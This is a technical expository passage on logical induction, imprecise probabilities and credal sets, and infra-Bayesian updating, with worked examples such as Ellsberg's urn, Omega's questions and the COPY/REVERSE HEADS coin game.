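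Finally, the algorithm has to set prices. Suppose we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the firm wants to buy at the current prices, or subtracting the number it wants to sell, while keeping the result between 0 and 1. This adjustment has no economic meaning and serves only as a mathematical device. Since the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm trades a sentence only if it is buying at $1 or selling at $0, and neither can make a profit. The algorithm searches by trial and error for fractions close enough to these prices that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, so its total gain stays below $1.

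This limits the number of swings. If the firm gains less than $1 and the other traders lose at most $2 of its money, the swing trader contributes less than $3. The weights of its copies add up to 2^(−k), so its own profit must be less than 3 × 2^k dollars. If it is tenth on the list, the limit is $3,072, or about 15,000 swings at $0.20 each. If it is fiftieth, the limit is about 17 quadrillion swings.

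### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many theorems besides convergence from the criterion alone. Most of the proofs show that some efficient trader could exploit a market that lacked the desired property.

If the axioms are consistent and the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that conflict with them, the limiting prices obey the probability axioms. Theorems end at 1 and refutable sentences at 0. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends strictly between 0 and 1. Its price can't fall to 0 because a trader could then exploit the market by spending $0.50 on a share when the price falls below 1/2, $0.25 on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but it could end up with any number of shares, each worth $1 in some plausible world.

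Coherence in the limit isn't impressive by itself, since a reasoner who gave every sentence a credence of 0 until its proof appeared, and then 1, would also end up certain of all the theorems. The theorem about timely learning is more interesting. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of theorems, one a day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long its proof is. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. The inductor comes to expect one of these outputs for the nth input by day n, long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

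Suppose the axioms prove that a program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2 on each input. The inductor's prices for the three outputs will approach a total of 1, even if it has no way to tell which is correct. Similarly, its price for "this digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% along a sequence of very distant digits, provided the digits look random to it. Looking random here means that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a subsequence where 7s appear more or less than 10% of the time.

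Calibration has conditions too. Suppose an efficient program can write down a sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and the inductor prices infinitely many of them close to 80%. If the frequency of truth among the sentences priced near 80% converges, it converges to about 80%, but it may not converge. For example, sentences might come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a cluster are true or false together, depending on an unpredictable digit of π. A price of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a long true cluster, most of the sentences priced at 50% will have been true. Here the theorem guarantees only that the running frequency keeps returning close to the price. The inductor's average error does go to zero on any subsequence sparse enough that it learns each answer before it has to predict the next.

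The martingale property holds approximately. For a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, the gap between the nth sentence's price on day n and the inductor's expectation of its price on a chosen later day goes to zero as n grows. Reflection holds only in a weakened form. Roughly, conditional on its future credence in a sentence being above p, the inductor's present credence is at least p, with a blurred boundary at p. The boundary must be blurred because of sentences like "my price on that later day will be below $0.50". If the future price is exactly $0.50, the sentence is false, so trusting that price would be a mistake. But given only that the price will be extremely close to $0.50, a credence of about 0.5 is reasonable.

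Logical inductors relax the Bayesian requirements further than Jeffrey did, since they satisfy even static rationality only approximately. On day 17, an inductor might have a credence of 0.12 in "A and B" and 0.01 in B, because it hasn't yet learned how these sentences are related. It can also raise a credence from zero, which even a radical probabilist's agent can't do. Conditionalization still works, in that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom every day gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

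### Running time, early errors and decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It has to run a growing list of traders and then search for prices by brute force. A "day" is one step in this process and may take an enormous amount of computing. The claim that the inductor gets ahead of proof therefore holds only if the length of the proofs grows faster than the computing time of each step. Otherwise, it would be quicker to look for the proof.

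The theorems also don't specify how many days the learning takes. In the proof of timely learning, a trader buys a theorem for less than its value, waits until it is proved, and then buys another. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem appears on day 10^n. A bet on the first theorem, made on day 1, pays off on day 10. A bet on the tenth theorem, made on day 10, pays off on day ten billion. The third bet would pay off on day 10^(ten billion). Garrabrant and colleagues designed this trader to make the proof easy, and a cleverer one could profit sooner, but they admit their bounds are poor.

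The logical induction criterion doesn't rule out terrible beliefs on any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23, or replaced its prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. This is a serious gap for someone who has to act on day 23.

One might also want a reasoner that has checked more and more cases of a general law, such as "every number has this property", to eventually become certain of it. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm can't guarantee this, because no computable procedure can do so while also being coherent in the limit. For example, an inductor for Peano arithmetic comes to expect that there is no proof of a contradiction up to any length you can compute, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

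The algorithm also doesn't choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about. Demski has suggested adding a simple rule that picks the action with the highest expected utility according to the inductor's conditional credences. One test case is an agent that only wants to press a button someday, no matter when, and so might keep putting it off. Demski argues informally that an agent following this rule would eventually press it. To keep waiting, the agent would have to become almost certain that it would press the button later, but he expects its credence that it never will to stay above zero. Kosoy replied that she would like to see a rigorous theorem.

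### Exploitability when nobody can place the bets

Kosoy also questioned the criterion itself. She asked why it should matter that a trader could exploit an agent's beliefs if the agent's environment offers no such trades, or if its utility function gives it no reason to care about them. In her view, good beliefs are valuable because they help an agent get what it wants, so the standards for belief should come from the standards for action.

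Demski agreed that this is a weakness and said he would welcome a formal link to practical success. But he argued that Dutch book reasoning has been very productive, since it leads to properties that are appealing for other reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar case. They listed properties that people had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit. Ten others followed, including calibration, coherence in the limit and trust in one's future beliefs.

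This is a good reason to study the criterion, but it doesn't fully answer Kosoy. If we accept the traders because of the properties they lead to, we need to defend those properties, and some have a clearer practical value than others. Trust in one's future credences has a clear value, because Skyrms showed that free information never has negative expected value for an agent with such trust. The value of convergence is less clear, because an agent may never have to act on a sentence whose price settles only after 17 quadrillion swings.

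### Traders as scientific theories

Richard Ngo argued in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that credences in true-or-false propositions work only in simple domains, and that we should instead assign degrees of truth to models of the world. He criticised logical induction in passing for its focus on propositions. In 2026, he withdrew that criticism and proposed that logical induction is a major step towards a formal account of scientific reasoning. He now compares the traders to theories, and a trader's wealth to a theory's degree of truth.

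Traders resemble scientific theories in some respects. Unlike a standard Bayesian hypothesis, a trader can bet on the few statements it can predict well and ignore the rest, much as the law of conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Many traders can succeed at once in different areas, whereas Bayesian hypotheses exclude one another. At any time, most traders have not yet joined the market, just as scientists have not yet thought of most theories.

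Ngo also points out that a trader earns nothing for explaining what people already knew, whereas physicists rightly counted the known drift in Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity. Sterkenburg and de Heide's fix had the same difficulty with the food inspector's five positive tests. Ngo adds that a trader can't pass its wealth on to an improved version of itself, whereas when scientists improve a theory by changing one part, the new version keeps much of the old one's credibility.

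Another problem is that theories don't compete for truth the way traders compete for wealth. If a mostly true theory were split into a hundred slight variants, each would still be mostly true but have only a hundredth of the wealth. The comparison is even looser in Garrabrant and colleagues' construction. A trader's winnings raise the limit on its orders, but its weight in the firm also depends on its place in the list. Ngo describes the list as running from simple traders to complex ones, but the construction works with any computable order, so two logical inductors could give the same successful trader very different weights.

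## Sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

A radical probabilist can change her credences in almost any way, but at each moment she has exactly one credence in every proposition. Even a logical inductor assigns a single probability to each sentence. Infra-Bayesianism builds on an older tradition that drops this requirement. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the relevant probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Under what is now called Knightian uncertainty, an agent does not assign a single probability to what it is uncertain about.

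In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses between bets as if she had a precise probability for every event and maximised her expected utility. This seemed to leave no room for sets of probabilities.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg produced the best-known challenge to Savage. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one marble, and a winning ticket pays $100.

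| Ticket | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the ticket with the known probability of winning both times. No single distribution justifies both choices, because preferring I to II requires red to be more probable than blue. Tickets III and IV both win on yellow, so preferring IV to III requires blue to be more probable than red.

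Ellsberg posed such choices to leading decision theorists. Several of them, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their answers after thinking it over. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

Not everyone chooses this way, and some later experiments suggest that the pattern is less common than people had thought. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offered an explanation in which people still have precise probabilities. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers you a bet on an urn may know or control what is in it, so people may have learned to distrust such bets.

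### Credal sets and maximin

A credal set represents one state of belief with many probability distributions. The set is closed, meaning it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. For Ellsberg's urn, it contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, blue some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − b.

Each member of the set C gives a bet f an expected value. The lowest and highest of these are the bet's lower and upper expectations:

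lower expectation of f = min { E_p(f) : p in C }

upper expectation of f = max { E_p(f) : p in C }.

Ticket II has a lower expectation of $0 and an upper expectation of $66.67. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book shaped the modern theory, interprets these as the highest price at which you are willing to buy the ticket and the lowest at which you are willing to sell it. At prices in between, you do neither, whereas someone with a single distribution is willing to do at least one of the two at any price.

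Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectations of tickets I to IV are $33.33, $0, $33.33 and $66.67, so someone who follows it picks I over II and IV over III, as Ellsberg's subjects did.

The philosopher Isaac Levi used credal sets with a more permissive rule. Roughly, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability distribution in the set, though Levi allowed further conditions. This rule permits the choices Ellsberg's subjects made, but also the opposite choices.

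In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler identified the preferences that lead to maximin. They kept most of the standard axioms but weakened independence, which requires that if you prefer f to g, you also prefer a coin toss between f and any third option h to a coin toss between g and h. Ellsberg's subjects violate independence. Let f be ticket I, g ticket II and h a ticket on yellow. The coin toss between I and the yellow ticket then amounts to ticket III at half the stakes, and the one between II and the yellow ticket amounts to ticket IV at half the stakes. The subjects prefer I to II, but they prefer the second coin toss to the first.

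Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with an option h that has the same value whatever happens. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tickets on blue and on yellow each have a lower expectation of $0, but a coin toss between them has an expectation of $33.33 under every distribution in the set. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if she chooses by maximin with some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

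### Why evidence might call for a set

The theorem doesn't show that a rational person should have such preferences. Some philosophers think she sometimes should, and their arguments are usually about evidence. James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight, meaning how much of it there is. Suppose you have watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and know nothing about a second coin. A Bayesian may give heads a credence of 0.5 in both cases. With credal sets, you can give heads exactly 0.5 for the first coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the second.

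Skyrms pointed out that a single distribution can also represent the difference between the two coins, because one more head will barely change your credence about the first but may change your credence about the second a lot. He is right, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, how much your credence would change gives you no reason to prefer betting on the first coin.

Another argument is that a single distribution can't treat equivalent descriptions alike. Suppose you know only that a car took between one and two hours to travel 60 miles. If you spread your credence evenly over the times, the probability that the car averaged more than 40 miles an hour is 1/2, but if you spread it evenly over the speeds, the probability is 2/3. The set of all distributions doesn't favour either description.

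### Bob, Ingrid and the predictor

Gelb uses credal sets to explain how infra-Bayesians deal with an opponent who is hard to model. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a predictor called Omega asks another player one of two yes-or-no questions. The player can answer yes or no, or decline to bet. A correct answer wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what the player will say.

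Bob is a Bayesian who thinks the four possible pairs of true answers are equally likely. If he ignores how Omega chooses the question, he expects to be right half the time and to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05 a round, so he bets. Suppose he would say yes to either question.

| True answers | Probability | Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 1/4 | either question | +$1.10 |
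| yes, no | 1/4 | the second | −$1 |
| no, yes | 1/4 | the first | −$1 |
| no, no | 1/4 | either question | −$1 |

He is right only when both his answers are right, so his expected result is ($1.10 − $3)/4 = −$0.475. The same is true of any other pair of answers he could choose.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the true answers but has no single opinion about how Omega chooses. Her credal set contains a distribution for every way Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. Whichever pair of answers she gives, her expected loss is $0.475 under one of these distributions. Declining has an expected value of $0 under all of them, so she declines by the maximin rule.

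Gelb calls this a Dutch book against Bob, though Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds, and a large loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. Omega knows the answers, and Demski objected that a bookie can take money from anyone if he knows something they don't. But Ingrid knows no more than Bob, and she loses nothing.

A Bayesian may reply that Bob has a bad model of Omega, and should expect it to ask whichever question he will get wrong. But Bob will decline only if his credence changes with what he is about to say, so that "yes" is probably wrong if he says yes and "no" is probably wrong if he says no. It isn't enough for him to think that Omega's choice depends on the true answers. Suppose Omega has asked the first question, and Bob's credence that the answer is yes is now p. Saying yes has an expected value of 2.1p − 1 dollars, and saying no has an expected value of 1.1 − 2.1p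 dollars. These add up to 10 cents, so at least one is 5 cents or more, and Bob will answer.

Gelb describes this as giving up the normal assumption that Bob's answer doesn't influence the truth, which leaves him with an odd picture of cause and effect. That seems too strong. Bob could treat his answer as a sign of what Omega predicted without thinking it changes anything. He would then have to let such evidence guide his choices, which causal decision theorists reject. He would also need a hypothesis about how well Omega predicts him. An exact model of Omega would have to include a model of Bob himself, but a rough one, such as "whatever I say is wrong three times in four", would be enough for this game. With her set, Ingrid doesn't need to have thought of the right hypothesis.

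If Omega is in fact choosing at random, her caution costs her 5 cents a round. She could do better than declining if she had a coin whose tosses Omega couldn't predict. By using it to answer at random, she would be right half the time whatever Omega asked, so the bet would be worth 5 cents under every member of her set. This is the kind of hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion allows for. Declining is therefore the best maximin choice only if she has no coin or Omega can predict it.

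### How more evidence can widen a credal set

The usual way to update a credal set is to discard any member that gave the evidence probability 0 and conditionalize each of the rest. In some cases, this leaves an agent with less definite opinions whatever she learns.

In a 2010 example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about a claim X. White writes whichever is true, X or not-X, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with X showing.

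Before you looked, your credence in heads was exactly 1/2. Each member of your credal set gives X some probability x. X can be showing because X is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability x/2, or because X is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability (1 − x)/2. The probability of heads given that X is showing is therefore x. Since x ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, your credence in heads now covers that whole range. If not-X had been showing, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which covers the same range.

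In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) define dilation as occurring when, for every possible result of an observation, the range of probabilities afterwards strictly contains the range before. According to Stewart and Nielsen's *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and his co-authors contrast dilation with Blackwell and Dubins's result that opinions merge in the long run. They consider dilation worth studying partly because the short run is often more interesting.

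White objected that you know in advance that your credence in heads will be the range from 0 to 1 after you see the coin, so by the reflection principle it should already be that range. Joyce and others reply that the range leaves out part of your state of belief. A probability function in your set that assigns 0.9 to X will assign 0.9 to heads if X is showing and 0.1 if not-X is showing, and these average to 1/2, its original probability for heads. Every function in the set has this martingale property, and the two observations lead to different sets even though the range for heads is the same.

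This reply seems right about belief. If you were nearly sure of X, seeing X would be good evidence for heads, so it makes sense for someone with no opinion about X to be unsure what the coin shows. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern also argue that a much broader range of theories allows rational agents to become less opinionated as they learn. But dilation shows that the width of a person's probability range can't simply measure how little evidence they have.

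The effect on decisions is harder to defend. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $1.10 or losing $1. Before you look, the bet has an expected value of 5 cents under every probability in your set. Once you have looked, its lower expectation is −$1, so under maximin you would decline it. You would therefore pay up to 5 cents not to look. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note the conflict with the classical result that free information is worth having before a decision. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two ways to avoid the problem, changing the update rule and restricting which credal sets are reasonable.

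### Plans that the agent won't carry out

You would do better in White's game if you could decide beforehand to look and then bet anyway, but after looking you would refuse to bet.

The same thing happens with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose you hold ticket IV, which wins on blue or yellow, and will learn whether the marble is yellow before you decide whether to swap it for ticket III, which wins on red or yellow. At the start, you plan to keep IV, because its lower expectation is $66.67 and that of III is only $33.33. If you learn that the marble is yellow, both tickets win. If you learn that it isn't, the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1 and the probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation of III is still $33.33, but that of IV falls to $0, so you swap. You therefore win if the marble is red or yellow, just as you would have with ticket III from the start, when you considered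 it the worse bet.

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider described a condition, called rectangularity, that prevents such reversals. Each distribution in the set has two parts, the probabilities for what you will learn and the conditional probabilities after you learn it. The set is rectangular if it also contains every distribution that combines the first part of one member with the second part of another.

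Ellsberg's set isn't rectangular. One member gives "not yellow" a probability of 1, and another gives red a probability of 1 if the marble isn't yellow. Combining them produces a distribution on which red is certain. Combining the lowest probability of "not yellow" (1/3) with the lowest probability of red given "not yellow" (also 1/3) gives red a probability of 1/9. With all the combinations included, the lower expectation of ticket IV is $0 and that of III is still $33.33, so you would prefer III from the start. Your choices no longer conflict, but you have given up your knowledge that a third of the marbles are red, and you no longer prefer IV as Ellsberg's subjects did. Infra-Bayesians instead record each distribution's expected payoff in the situations that didn't occur, so the agent can keep following its original plan.

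### Credal sets that never learn

Suppose that two hypotheses about a coin, of which exactly one is true, give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each head is then nine times as likely on one as on the other. If a member of the credal set starts with credence x in the hypothesis that favours heads, its credence after one head is

9x / (9x + 1 − x).

| Range at the start | After one head | After two heads |
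|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.988 | 0.9 to 0.999 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.009 to 0.9999 | 0.075 to 0.99999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The last row stays the same however many heads come up. For any number between 0 and 1, some member of the set started with a probability low enough that it has now risen to exactly that number. Philosophers call this belief inertia. An agent who starts without an opinion, and represents this by including every distribution, will never form an opinion.

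Walley wasn't troubled by this. He thought that complete ignorance is a rather trivial state, and that people who want to learn should start with a set close to it but short of it. The table shows that this works, since even the range from 0.001 to 0.999 soon narrows. Susanna Rinard concludes that the full range is never a legitimate state of belief.

But someone who adopted credal sets to avoid going beyond her evidence now has to explain why she left out credences below 0.001. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma in which the agents who seem to respect their evidence fail to learn, and the ways of letting them learn seem to conflict with the evidence. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem is quite general. Another approach is to discard members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability, even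 if it was above zero, though nobody seems to have fully worked this out as an answer to inertia. Bradley argues that some imprecise models still do better overall than a single distribution when judged by coherence, learning and indifference to how the problem is described.

This dilemma is less of a problem for infra-Bayesians, because they don't claim that a credal set has to include every probability distribution the evidence allows. They use credal sets as hypotheses, and an agent can learn which of several is right.

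### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that no acceptable rule for choosing goes with imprecise credences. He imagines someone who knows in advance that they will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to reject both.

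An agent with a single credence in rain never rejects both Bet A and Bet B, because she favours A if her credence is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. But if she has a set of credences ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet is favourable on some of them and unfavourable on others. Levi's rule therefore allows her to reject A and then reject B.

A stricter rule would prevent this, for instance by having her bet as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of her range. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. Elga objects that if her evidence doesn't justify a precise credence, it doesn't justify a precise price either.

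She might instead take her earlier choices into account and accept B because she has already rejected A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same consequences for her whether she has just rejected A or was never offered it, so rejecting B can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

Elga had included maximin among the rules that allow an agent to reject both bets. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A maximin agent who looks ahead sees that if she accepts A, she will then accept B, since holding both guarantees $5, while A alone has a lower expectation of −$5. If she rejects A, she will also reject B, whose lower expectation alone is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. So she accepts A. She also treats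 Sally's two cases alike, because she rejects B in both.

Elga adds that maximin has other drawbacks, including violating classical axioms and leading people to pay to avoid information. How much these drawbacks matter depends partly on one's view of Ellsberg's choices. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable has already rejected the independence axiom, but it is much harder to see why a reasonable person would pay not to look at a coin.

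Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, defend more permissive rules and argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. On their view, a rule may permit someone to reject both bets as long as it also permits her to accept both. They compare her to a person choosing between goods she can't rank, who may also make permissible choices that together leave her worse off. Elga's argument would imply that no such goods exist, which seems too much to conclude from two bets. Still, his agent knows beforehand that accepting both bets would earn her $5 for certain, and a rule that doesn't require her to do so provides very little guidance.

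Some argue that impartial altruists are unaware of so many possible consequences, and must have such imprecise credences, that they are never justified in preferring one action to another. Vasco Grilo rejects this argument in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, because he agrees with Elga that credences should be precise. But that conclusion doesn't follow from imprecise credences alone. Maximin ranks every pair of options, however wide the credal set, so the argument also needs a rule like Levi's that leaves some pairs unranked.

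## Infra-Bayesian beliefs and how they are updated

In most work on imprecise probability, a single credal set represents everything a person believes about some question. An infra-Bayesian agent can have many credal sets. It treats each one as a hypothesis about the world and has a prior over these hypotheses, much as a Bayesian has a prior over distributions.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

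The hypothesis that every second bit of an endless string is 0 does not constrain the other bits. In some distributions in its set, the other bits are fair coin tosses. In others, they are the binary digits of π or follow a pattern that no computer program could produce. The set is convex because if two distributions each give probability 1 to every second bit being 0, any mixture of them does too.

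In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explains why a Bayesian can't achieve the same thing with a prior over all these distributions. The average of many distributions is also a distribution, so it gives every bit a definite probability of being 0. If the seventh bit's probability is one half, the Bayesian will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if that bit is 0. An infra-Bayesian with only this hypothesis will pay nothing for that ticket, but up to a dollar for a similar ticket on the eighth bit.

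A hypothesis can also specify how bits are related. One example is the set of distributions on which the first bit is certain to equal the second. Across this set, the probability that the first bit is 0 ranges from 0 to 1, and so does the probability that the second bit is 0. But the agent will pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the two bits match.

Such a hypothesis is true if the real process is in the set. This is a much weaker requirement than realizability, because a process too complicated for the agent to represent may still have a simple property.

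### Two environments and a fair coin

Appel and Kosoy use a small game to show why credal sets are not enough once an agent has to update. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward between 0 and 1. It may be in either of two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and does not assign them probabilities.

| | Coin heads, says "heads" | Coin heads, says "tails" | Coin tails, says "heads" | Coin tails, says "tails" |
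|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent can compare complete plans by their expected rewards.

| On heads, says | On tails, says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

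By maximin, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens.

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately. Both environments gave heads a probability of 1/2, so neither is ruled out. Saying "heads" yields 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" yields 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both options have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails", although its plan depended on saying it.

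The conflict would be sharper if saying "heads" after seeing heads gave a reward of 0.2 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The best plan would still be to say "tails" every time. But after seeing heads, the agent would compare a worst case of 0.2 for "heads" with 0 for "tails", and would break its plan by saying "heads". Updating each distribution separately therefore doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency, which means that an agent's choices after an observation agree with the plan it preferred beforehand.

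The agent could do better in the original game if it could randomise. If it said "tails" with probability 3/4 after heads, and always after tails, it would expect 0.625 in both environments. Updating separately would again lead to the wrong choice, this time a probability of 1/2. Appel and Kosoy consider only agents that don't randomise, partly because randomising requires a source of random bits that nothing else in the environment can read or affect.

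### The update rule

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, describes two faults in updating each distribution separately. The agent loses track of which distributions predicted the observation well, and it may abandon its plan. Infra-Bayesians correct the first by letting distributions shrink, and the second by giving each one a constant.

Each member of the agent's set is now a pair (θ, b). The first part, θ, is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1. The constant b is the expected reward from branches that the agent's observations have ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and the value of a list of rewards f is the lowest value that any pair gives it:

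value of f = min { E_θ[f] + b : (θ, b) in the set }.

Here E_θ[f] is the sum of θ(x) × f(x) over all outcomes x. At the start, each θ is an ordinary distribution and each b is 0, so the minimum of E_θ[f] + b over all pairs (θ, b) is the lower expectation of a credal set.

Suppose the agent observes O, and let g be the rewards it would have received if O had not happened. The raw update is

(θ, b) → (θ restricted to O, b + E_θ[g outside O]).

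The agent removes the part of θ outside O, as in ordinary conditioning, but adds the expected reward from that part to the constant. In the coin game, the agent would have said "tails" if the coin had landed tails. That branch has probability 1/2 and gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the constants are 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Measure left on heads | Constant | Value of saying "heads" | Value of saying "tails" |
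|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| REVERSE HEADS | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Worst case | | | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as those of the two plans before the toss, so the agent still says "tails".

The last step is to rescale the set so that a reward of 0 in every remaining outcome has value 0 and a reward of 1 has value 1. After the raw update, these values are 0.25 and 0.75. The agent therefore subtracts 0.25 from each constant and then divides every measure and constant by 0.5. Each measure now totals 1, and the constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now has value 0 and saying "tails" has value 0.5. Rescaling never changes which option is better.

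The result is no longer a credal set, even though both measures are ordinary distributions again. With a credal set, halving all of an option's rewards halves its value. Here, "tails" pays 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Halving those rewards would leave the value of "tails" at 0.5, because the constant for COPY stays the same.

The rule also prevents the reversal with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose you hold the ticket on blue or yellow, and learn that the marble isn't yellow. Each distribution gives blue some probability b between 0 and 2/3, and yellow 2/3 − b. Both tickets win on yellow, so the constant is $100 × (2/3 − b) whichever you hold. Keeping your ticket is worth $100 × b plus that constant, for a total of $66.67 whatever b is. Swapping it for the ticket on red or yellow is worth $33.33 plus the constant, for a total of only $33.33 in the worst case, when b is 2/3. So you keep your ticket,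 as you planned.

A credal set normally has infinitely many members, but an agent doesn't have to update them all. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent for simple problems that stores only the corners of its set. The corners are enough because the raw update turns straight lines into straight lines, so it never creates a new corner, and because the lowest value is always at a corner.

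### Old and new notation

The 2020 posts call a pair (θ, b) an a-measure, short for "affine measure". They also allow measures with negative parts, called sa-measures, if b is large enough to compensate for those parts. This notation is now obsolete, though Aryal and colleagues still use a-measures.

The current reference is Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, whose fifth part is *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, so her agent looks for the option with the smallest worst-case loss. She calls θ a contribution if it gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1 and the total is at most 1. A supracontribution, Θ, is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution and, for each of its members, every smaller contribution. The expected loss is

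E_Θ[L] = max { E_θ[L] : θ in Θ }.

Including the smaller contributions makes no difference to this maximum, because they never have a larger loss.

Gelb describes a supracontribution as a fuzzy set of distributions, meaning that a distribution can belong to it to some degree. The degree is the largest number p for which p times the distribution is in the set. Suppose a credal set contains two distributions and their mixtures, and the first gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.01. If the agent would have lost nothing had it observed something else, the update shrinks the first to a total of 0.5 and the second to 0.01. Rescaling turns these totals into 1 and 0.02. If the two distributions now predict different outcomes, 1 and 0.02 are also their degrees of membership. The second can contribute a loss of at most 0.02, so it rarely matters.

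Supracontributions have no constant, so they are enough for this update only because the agent could lose nothing in the other branch. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent expects a loss of 0.25 from the tails branch and needs a constant to record it. Gelb's sequence doesn't discuss updating, and the pairs are the simplest way to write the general rule.

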